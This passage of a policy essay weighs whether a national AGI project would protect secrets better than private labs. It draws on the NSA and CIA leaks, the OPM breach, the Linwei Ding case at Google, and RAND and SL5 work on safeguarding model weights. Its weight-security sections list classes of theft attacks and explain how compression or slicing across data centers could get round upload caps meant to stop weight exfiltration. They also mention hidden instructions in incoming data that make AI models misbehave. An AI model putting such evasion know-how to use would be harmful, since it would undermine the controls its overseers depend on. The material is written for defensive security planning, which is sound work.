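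Ten years later, nobody has faced charges over the leak. Martin had access to the same kind of information, but the group kept posting while he was in custody, as SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up* points out. Some former NSA staff suspected another insider. In September 2016, Reuters reported that investigators were focusing on a different theory, that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them (Fortune, 2016).

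Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how a hacking group linked to China used some of the tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Nobody outside the group knows how it got them, but CBS News reported technical evidence that the group may have watched the NSA use them and made its own versions. If so, it didn't need an insider or a break-in at the agency. A hacking tool has to run on an opponent's computer, which gives the opponent a chance to study it. An AGI model kept at a guarded site and queried from outside would not expose its weights in this way, although a rival could still learn something from its answers.

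### The theft of the clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it held the records of most background investigations for clearances. Hackers stole records from it, and anyone the government had investigated since 2000 was "highly likely" to be affected, according to OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). The records covered 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, mostly spouses and partners. They could include an applicant's debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

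Krebs on Security (2016) sets out the timeline from a congressional investigation. In March 2014 OPM discovered that a hacker was inside its network and decided to watch the intruder to learn more. On 7 May, during this monitoring, a second hacker logged in with credentials from a company that did background checks for OPM. The agency expelled the first hacker on 27 May and believed it had solved the problem. The second hacker copied the investigation files in July and August, took 4.2 million personnel records in December and began taking the fingerprints in March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the second hacker on 15 April 2015.

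OPM had plenty of warning. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit alleged that its inspector general had reported serious security weaknesses every year from 2007 to 2013, and that OPM kept running several systems he had advised it to shut down in 2014. A federal appeals court assumed these allegations were true to decide whether the case could proceed (*In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, published by FindLaw). The House Oversight Committee called the theft preventable in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), and its investigators thought that requiring a second proof of identity at remote login would have kept the intruder out.

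Most accounts attribute the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers were missing from OPM's files. China could therefore identify likely CIA officers by checking which supposed State Department employees at the Beijing embassy were not in the files. The CIA reportedly withdrew some officers for this reason.

Classified programmes depended on OPM's databases, though the databases were not themselves a classified programme. An AGI project that cleared its researchers would depend on similar records. A rival who stole its vetting files would learn who worked there, who was in debt, and who had relatives abroad to threaten. Many AI researchers have never applied for a clearance, so the 2014 theft probably missed them, and clearing them would create the records a rival would most like to have. Krebs also reports an intelligence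 source's worry that hackers who could steal the files unnoticed might have been able to alter them and grant clearances to their own recruits. No public evidence shows that this happened.

### Secrets that lasted

Some digital secrets have lasted a long time. One of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published contained a list of project names, including Fast16, with a note that there was nothing to see. In April 2026 researchers announced that they had found and examined Fast16, malware from 2005 designed to tamper with software that Iranian nuclear scientists allegedly used. Its place on the list suggests that the United States or an ally built it. If so, its makers kept the secret for two decades, even though the program had to run on other people's computers and its name had been public for years.

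The CIA also seems to have kept some of the files on the Vault 7 network secret. A folder called Gold held the final versions of all the tools developed there, and the reviewers judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to steal. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. The judgment could be wrong, because WikiLeaks claimed to have much more than it had published. If it is right, barriers inside a network can protect the most valuable files even after an insider has started stealing.

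In a third example, the FBI learned from an informant that Oscar Seborer had spied at Los Alamos, and its knowledge stayed secret for more than 60 years.

These secrets were easier to keep than an AGI project's would be. The FBI could protect its informant mostly by doing nothing. Fast16 probably needed a small team, and once the program was finished, few people needed to handle it. Researchers on an AGI project would have to use its secrets every day and would keep producing new ones. Gold is the closest parallel, because a file of model weights can also be large and kept behind extra barriers. But size and barriers wouldn't help much to protect an algorithmic insight that someone can explain in ten minutes.

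### Why there is no failure rate

Three of the five losses in the table came to light because the stolen material was published. A foreign intelligence service would normally keep quiet about what it had stolen. One reason, according to *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017), is that a country that published a mole's material while the mole was still in danger would never recruit another. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if the Vault 7 thief had been working for a state, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". They thought this was also true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialized networks. The public record therefore underrepresents spies relative to leakers, even though spies matter more to an AGI project.

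Detection times have the same bias. The delays of about a year come from thefts that somebody has already found, so the average leaves out any theft that takes 30 years to surface or never does.

The public record also leaves out successes, because an agency can't announce that a secret programme is still secret. Outsiders therefore don't know how many programmes have kept their secrets. Five serious losses would be a terrible record for ten programmes but a fairly good one for a thousand. Even official findings often reach the public by accident. The CIA wrote its Vault 7 review for internal use, and the redacted excerpt became public only after it was used as evidence in a trial, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

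Some suspected thefts are hard to count. In 1999 a congressional committee alleged that China had stolen design information about the W88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. Investigators had suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors brought 59 counts against him for mishandling nuclear weapons files, some of which he had copied onto portable tapes, but they never charged him with giving anything to China. After nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the rest, and the judge apologized to him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about the investigation.

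Lee had broken security rules, but no court established how China learned about the W88 or who was responsible. The case is therefore weak evidence about Chinese spying at the laboratory. It is better evidence of the harm a mistaken accusation can do. A national AGI project would want to employ Chinese-born researchers, and some might leave if investigators treated a colleague as they treated Lee.

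### Clearances, isolated networks and insiders

Snowden, Martin and the CIA employee all held security clearances. So did Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who was sentenced to 66 months in prison for taking home "massive troves" of classified material, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*. When investigators re-examined Snowden in 2011, they did not speak to his former CIA supervisors, who had recorded repeated problems with his behaviour, and the only character references they consulted were his mother and girlfriend. A better investigation might have raised doubts about him, but many people who quarrel with their managers never steal anything.

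Clearances probably keep out some unsuitable people, but one thief is enough to give away important secrets. If one cleared person in 10,000 stole such secrets each year, a team of 300 would have about a 14% chance of at least one theft over five years, and a workforce of 5,000 would have a 92% chance. The true rate is unknown, and a rival would try harder to recruit from the smaller team. But the arithmetic supports one part of the case for a merged project, that fewer people would know the secrets.

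Isolated networks seem to make theft harder for anyone who isn't on site. Snowden and the CIA employee each had to be physically present, whereas the OPM hackers could work from anywhere. That is a real advantage against China, which has far more hackers than it could place inside an American laboratory. The size of the advantage is unclear, because neither side would be keen to publicize a remote break-in to a classified network. Isolation can also encourage neglect. The CIA monitored its main network well but was slow to extend that monitoring to the separate ones, where the hacking tools were.

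Once an insider is at work, the most useful defences are logs that someone checks, limits on removable drives, and rules that require two people to approve a transfer. House investigators thought that fairly simple measures like these would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. None of these measures requires government ownership, and the government was slow to adopt them even after his leaks. In July 2014, a year after the first disclosures, the NSA had not finished many of its planned improvements, including some simple ones. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA still had too many users with special privileges and did not consistently lock up its servers.

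The NSA has since increased its monitoring of employees, and one of its security directors said in 2019 that the insider risk "will never be down to zero". The agency may be much better protected now than it was in 2013. But after more than three years it had fixed only some of the problems, even though it had money, expertise and a very public reason to hurry. A new AGI project might produce its most valuable secrets in less time than that.

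## What do recent thefts from US technology firms show?

The failures at the NSA and the CIA count against a national project only if private companies protect their secrets better. The most detailed evidence comes from Google, where a software engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. His trial in January 2026 made public how he did it and why Google took 19 months to notice.

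### How Ding copied the files

Ding, who was born in China, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centers that train and run large AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of chips working as one machine. Google designs some of its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems that connect them. Ding's job gave him access to internal documents about both.

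In 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, according to The Wire China, which drew on the trial evidence. Several rejections followed before the recruiter introduced him in April 2022 to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. The two men spoke by video in May, and on 21 May Ding uploaded his first 129 files. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer.

He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account, none of which required hacking. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates these uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. He copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, and prosecutors called 105 of the documents trade secrets. The trade secrets covered the design of Google's chips, the software that coordinates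 thousands of them and a custom network card, but did not include model weights.

Rongshu failed to attract the investors it approached, and Ding left it in April 2023 to found his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice president as a reference, using an email address he had set up. In November 2023 he told an audience of investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms on Google's scale, and that he was one of them. According to a company document, Zhisuan needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

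It is unclear whether the files benefited China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the 105 documents. In April 2023, after Ding had been copying files for almost a year, one investor turned down the Rongshu pitch because it left too many technical points unexplained. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone.

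Ding could also have helped a Chinese company without taking any files, by using what he remembered, which monitoring uploads cannot detect. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether confidentiality rules covered Google's internal library, Ding answered that they covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. His employment agreement was stricter than that.

### Why Google missed it

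Google already had many of the defences that a security consultant would recommend. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, required a second proof of identity at login and limited network access for employees travelling to China. It also had an alarm that went off when someone's badge and laptop appeared to be in different places.

Restrictions on who could read the documents may have been much weaker. The indictment says that only employees whose work involved the trade secrets could access them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. They had an interest in saying so, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. But if they were roughly right, Google barely compartmentalized those files.

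The monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, far too many for people to check. It looked for clues such as a document's author or the folder it came from. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed these clues, which made the software less likely to flag his files.

Google had a good chance to catch Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files to a personal account. An investigator called him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in Beijing during the call, while an intern in California was swiping his badge so that he would seem to be at work. The location alarm should have caught the mismatch, but Google did not flag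 it.

Near the end of December, someone outside the company told Google about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The same search on 8 December would have found them three weeks sooner. The FBI raided his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Without the tip, he would probably have left the country before Google detected the theft, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting it.

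A spy more careful than Ding would have been harder to catch. Ding advertised his work at Google from a stage, and the judge in his case described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An insider like Ding ranks no higher than grade 3 on RAND's scale, at least two grades below a top-priority Chinese operation.

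This supports the view that companies will not become secure enough if left alone, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would do better. The theft at Google went undetected for 19 months, which is longer than the NSA took to discover Snowden's theft but far shorter than the time Harold Martin's hoarding went unnoticed.

### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before the trial that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

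Most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state dated from late 2023. He had met a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state-controlled bodies as possible customers and applied to a government programme that recruits talent from abroad. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

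On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts, largely because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding hoped to work with state bodies began in September 2023. He did have such plans when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. But at a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the judge said prosecutors had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft.

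Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand. In June the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

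On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports conflict on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000.

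The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

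Descriptions of Ding as a convicted Chinese spy are therefore out of date, and some went beyond the evidence even before the acquittal. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. He cited the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, which mentions no such encounter.

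### Other cases

Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company in the Los Angeles area, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. The stolen technology was for US government systems that detect nuclear missile launches, track missiles and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice.

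Gong's employer was a private firm doing defence work, which is close to the contractor model Aschenbrenner has in mind. Government customers and military uses did not prevent the theft. Gong is a dual citizen of the United States and China, so a rule that admitted only American citizens would not have excluded him.

An older case concerns DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited DuPont employees to steal the method and sold it to the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. His contracts with Pangang between 1998 and 2011 were worth about $28 million. The case doesn't involve AI, but it shows what a long theft for a state-owned buyer looks like. Prosecutors also alleged that Pangang worked with unknown hackers to get into DuPont's computers, according to IP Update's *Absent Proof of Government Ownership on an EEA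 Sovereign Immunity Defense*.

AI companies face attacks from outside as well. Mahmood's testimony cites a 2024 OpenAI report that a Chinese cyber-espionage group had sent the company's employees deceptive emails tailored to each recipient. He presents this as an attempt and does not claim the group stole anything.

| Target | What the attackers took or wanted | Route | Link to a state | Measures that would probably have helped |
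|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding) | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Employee uploaded files to a personal account | Judge found it unproven; appeal pending | Blocking uploads to personal accounts; a full search of past activity |
| Defence research company (Gong) | Missile-detection technology | Engineer transferred files | Not needed for the charge he admitted | Limits on bulk transfers |
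| DuPont (Liew and Pangang) | Method for making a pigment | Recruited employees; alleged hacking | Liew convicted of economic espionage; charges against Pangang dropped | Narrower access; warnings about foreign recruiters |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Deceptive emails to employees | Alleged | Email filtering; logins that a stolen password cannot unlock |

None of these cases involves a confirmed theft of model weights. Drawing on Harris and Harris's largely anonymous interviews, Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. The insiders may be right, and a competent state would try to leave no trace. But a widespread belief among employees is much weaker evidence than the logs and files used to convict Ding.

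### Proving that a state was responsible

The Justice Department charged the Pangang companies in 2012, in the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise for economic espionage. Pangang spent years contesting whether prosecutors had properly delivered the court summons, and the trial began only on 7 July 2026. Six days later the department permanently dropped all the charges, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*.

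The department gave no reason, so the dismissal is weak evidence about the strength of the case. Much of the alleged conduct was decades old and took place in two countries, which would make any charge hard to prove. Liew's conviction shows that courts do sometimes convict people of economic espionage. He had sold secrets to state-owned companies for years, whereas Ding had only hoped for state customers.

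The case also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as acting for the Chinese state, since a thief can serve the government's plans without taking orders from it. Pangang argued that it was so closely tied to the government that American courts could not prosecute it. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025) notes that China had publicly made this type of titanium dioxide production a priority in the 1990s. The court decided that Pangang resembled an ordinary commercial company and had no immunity, even though it was state-owned and the theft advanced a government priority.

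The thief's motive matters for judging how large the threat is. It may matter less to the company that loses the secrets, because a Chinese start-up could later pass stolen designs to the government, whatever its founder intended. If Ding was acting for himself, his case shows that one engineer could defeat Google's monitoring, but not how much more a professional intelligence service could take. Counting every theft that benefits a Chinese company as a state operation would overstate how often the state attacks and understate its skill.

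### What companies could do alone

Google needed no help to take most of the measures that would have stopped Ding. It could have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, or at least required a second person to approve them. It could have limited each document to the staff who needed it. On 8 December, its investigator could have searched two years of Ding's activity instead of accepting a signed promise. Google could also have learned about Zhisuan from public sources, because the day after Ding's presentation, MiraclePlus published a description of him and his work at Google.

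Google could afford all of these measures. It seems to have lacked a strong enough reason to accept the inconvenience, which is the incentive problem Aschenbrenner describes. The government could provide that reason without a merger, by making such measures a condition of federal contracts or requiring them by law.

Other measures need the state. Only the FBI could search Ding's house before his flight. Intelligence agencies can also watch foreign recruiters and warn a company that one of its engineers is talking to them, which would have helped from 2020 onwards. The White House has already committed to sharing intelligence about Chinese distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this kind of help does not require government ownership either.

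Security clearances would also have made a difference. They normally go only to American citizens, so a national project that required them would not have hired Ding, a Chinese national. That is an advantage, but the same rule keeps out many honest and talented people. Without the citizenship rule, Ding would probably have passed a background check in 2019, more than a year before he began talking to the recruiter.

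A national project could also threaten heavier punishment if it classified its work. Ding received less than a year for trade-secret theft, while Pho received five and a half years and Martin nine for taking classified material home. The government can classify some work inside private companies, as it does with defence contractors, so this advantage comes from classification more than from ownership. Heavier punishment may not deter someone who plans to leave the country. Ding joked to a colleague in China that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time, though he did return, only briefly.

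### Warnings to Congress and suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Speakers at three congressional hearings in 2026 warned about Chinese theft of American technology. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, spoke at the first, in April. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China in June that Beijing combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment to steal commercial secrets (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

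In July the House Intelligence Committee heard from several former officials. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at the leading AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because fighting terrorism had drawn resources away. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told security agencies to help protect AI, but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum technology. The former officials wanted more government protection for private AI companies, a much smaller change than replacing those companies with a national project.

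Mahmood also presented Chinese-born researchers as a risk in themselves. He said that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China. He added that a Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and that Chinese spies put immense pressure on Chinese nationals doing research abroad.

That pressure deserves attention, especially when a researcher has close family in China. But the law applies to every Chinese citizen, so investigators can't use it to identify who is passing on secrets. If one Chinese-born researcher in 1,000 were a spy, an agency that suspected them all would be wrong about 999 of every 1,000. Investigators who relied on birthplace would also have missed Theodore Hall at Los Alamos and Snowden at the NSA.

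John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, answered Shedd at the June hearing. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," he said. Other witnesses and lawmakers agreed that the United States must resist Chinese spying but argued that broad suspicion of students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the country less secure.

Recent history gives them some support. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese economic espionage and related crimes. It led to cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was overwhelming, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the charges if another country had been involved, according to Law360's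 *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Unfair suspicion could weaken security as well as harm the people suspected. Researchers who expect investigators to treat them as suspects are less likely to report an approach from a foreign recruiter, and some will take their knowledge to another country. Companies have better evidence than birthplace. Ding, for example, had an undisclosed second job, his badge and laptop were on different continents, and he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account.

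## How could model weights be stolen, and can they be protected?

Ding took documents about chips and software, not a trained model. But RAND's 2024 study of model weights counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It bases this count on press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

### Where the weights are, and how thieves could reach them

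A developer needs the weights in several places at once. During training, they are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves copies in case a machine fails. Researchers load other copies to refine the model, test it or study its inner workings. Once the developer sells access to the model, every data center that runs it for customers needs a copy too.

According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, in November 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to partner with all three major cloud providers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design. Jang points out that the weights can be no safer than the weakest of these chips and data centers.

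Encryption gives limited protection because a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Confidential computing reduces the risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's administrators cannot read. According to Irregular, a security company that published a design for such systems with Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for security levels SL4 and SL5 where it is available. Jang reports that Google's chips do not yet support it.

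RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and sorts them into nine classes. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

| Class of attack | Methods listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into revealing passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Flaws or planted back doors in login and encryption systems |
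| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading the faint signals that electronics give off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-ins |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code before the developer receives it |
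| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate |

A defence against one class of attack does little against the others. A company with flawless software could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for a state. States can also reuse tools and access from earlier operations, so each new theft costs them less than an outsider would guess.

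RAND's experts mostly agreed on how feasible the digital break-ins were. They gave very different answers about physical intrusion, tampered supplies and human spies, though they agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Most people who work with a model only need to ask it questions or run tests on it, and a developer can let them do this through an interface that offers no way to copy the weights. The architecture is harder to protect because many engineers have to know it and one of them could memorize it. Algorithmic insights are harder still because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, they generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact.

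The weights also make a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An unrestricted line that carries 10 gigabits a second would move the file in about 27 minutes. If the facility let out only 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 2,000 days, or nearly five and a half years.

By then the stolen weights would be worth little. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed to train an equally good model every eight months, a rival could train one with about one three-hundredth of the computing power the original took.

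A limit on total uploads can keep protecting model weights after other defences have failed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers an attacker who has complete control of the servers that run a model. Even then, the limit might stop the attacker from sending the weights out while still letting customers receive answers. It is also fairly simple to enforce.

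The 2,000-day figure is a best case, though. A thief can compress the file before sending it, and may not mind if unpacking it is slow. Compressing it to a sixteenth of its size would cut the time to 125 days, and compressing it to a hundredth would cut it to 20 days. A thief inside 50 data centers, each with its own copy and its own cap, could take a different slice from each and finish in 40 days even without compression. The cap also has to cover every route out of a data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists management networks and covert channels among these routes, as well as the main connection.

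Popular products are harder to protect this way because they send out so much text. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* assumes that a developer sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that its model is about the same size. A cap loose enough to allow that traffic would let a thief take the whole model in a day. Compressing the legitimate text tenfold would allow a tighter cap, so the theft would take ten days. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes screening outgoing data with a language model, since disguised weights should be less predictable than ordinary text. Output would be much easier to cap for a model that serves only a few hundred researchers than for one with millions of customers.

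Limiting how much data can leave a network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Snowden took his files from classified networks that were already separate from the internet. A cap doesn't protect small secrets either, because a gigabyte can hold several hundred thousand pages of plain text. It also doesn't stop rivals from training their own models on answers they obtained as customers.

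### What SL5 requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed public description of SL5, the top level on RAND's scale. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a facility that met all of it would still need many other measures.

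Its main intended user is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a company would earn less of its money from customers and more from using the model internally, so it could accept isolation that would ruin a service open to the public.

The development network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, and only machines in an enclave can use the weights directly. Each enclave is in a single facility. A program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there, so researchers can't write a few lines of code and try them on the model straight away. They can experiment more freely in the wider network, where AI models may also run experiments on confined machines.

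Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The gigabyte a day used above is only an illustration. To stay under the limit, a developer could send out the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. The best model could also write a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

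Larger amounts of data have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange huge amounts of data. It would also sometimes give staff a legitimate reason to carry weights out of an enclave, and a network cap doesn't cover drives.

The chips need protections that a buyer cannot add later. Each chip must block its host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data, although Thiergart and colleagues describe two promising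 ways to prevent this.

An attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all of these protections. Developers would therefore have to track their suppliers, test a sample of chips before accepting them and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. Thiergart and colleagues would also check incoming data, since text or code from outside can contain hidden instructions that make an AI model misbehave. They require automatic screening, with human review of anything suspicious, but admit that even the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

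The building rules come largely from US government standards for rooms that hold highly classified material. They forbid wireless devices, and they forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of stray electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold.

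Staff fall into five tiers. Only members of the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Candidates fill in a private version of the form the government uses for security clearances, and for the higher tiers the company interviews them and their referees. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months.

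These rules would have made some of the earlier thefts much harder. Ding could not have uploaded files from an isolated network to a personal account, and Snowden would have needed an accomplice. But the CIA network from which the Vault 7 tools were stolen had met all of the agency's requirements. A company could satisfy the SL5 draft on paper and still fail to protect its weights if nobody read the logs or if tired staff approved each other's requests without checking them.

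### A sealed data center for finished models

Stricter protection becomes practical once a model is finished and its owner only wants to run it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for data centers that would run trained models, which the industry calls "inference", at SL5. The design splits the system into parts so that an attacker who gets into one does not automatically get into the others.

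Data travels between the parts through data diodes, links that can carry it in only one direction. In a typical diode, one end can only transmit and the other can only receive, so a hacker can't reverse the flow by changing the software. A model that answers questions must still send its answers out, and a thief could try to hide stolen data in them.

RAND also calls for formal verification of the most important components. Engineers prove mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only some. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple systems, and RAND's design keeps features to a minimum. They don't protect against a wrong specification or a conspiracy among trusted employees.

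RAND says owners could build these centers today with proven technologies. But it also recommends that they start detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is more about available parts and methods than about a working building.

The design requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could probably use a model under these conditions, but AGI researchers mostly could not develop one, because they constantly change their software and need to examine the model when an experiment fails.

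A thief could also steal a new model's weights from the training site before the owner moved the finished model to a sealed center. The RAND design would therefore protect a national project's finished models much better than the one it was still training. To protect that model, the project would need something closer to the weight enclaves.

### How well developers protect weights today

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says its protections are designed to stop most criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not state-sponsored programmes that target the company. The report also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit employees with this access.

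Anthropic already uses weaker forms of several SL5 measures. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and lets only approved software run on staff devices. People with special privileges in its cloud systems must log in again every hour. The company may have improved its security since February, but outsiders can't easily tell because it has removed details of its current protections from its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. All full-time employees receive the complete version, so a spy on the staff could read it.

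*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, two levels below what they would need to defend against a top-priority state operation. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, also describes the leading developers as unprotected against a state that made them a priority target. Neither assessment is based on everything the companies know about their own defences, but Anthropic's own account supports the same conclusion.

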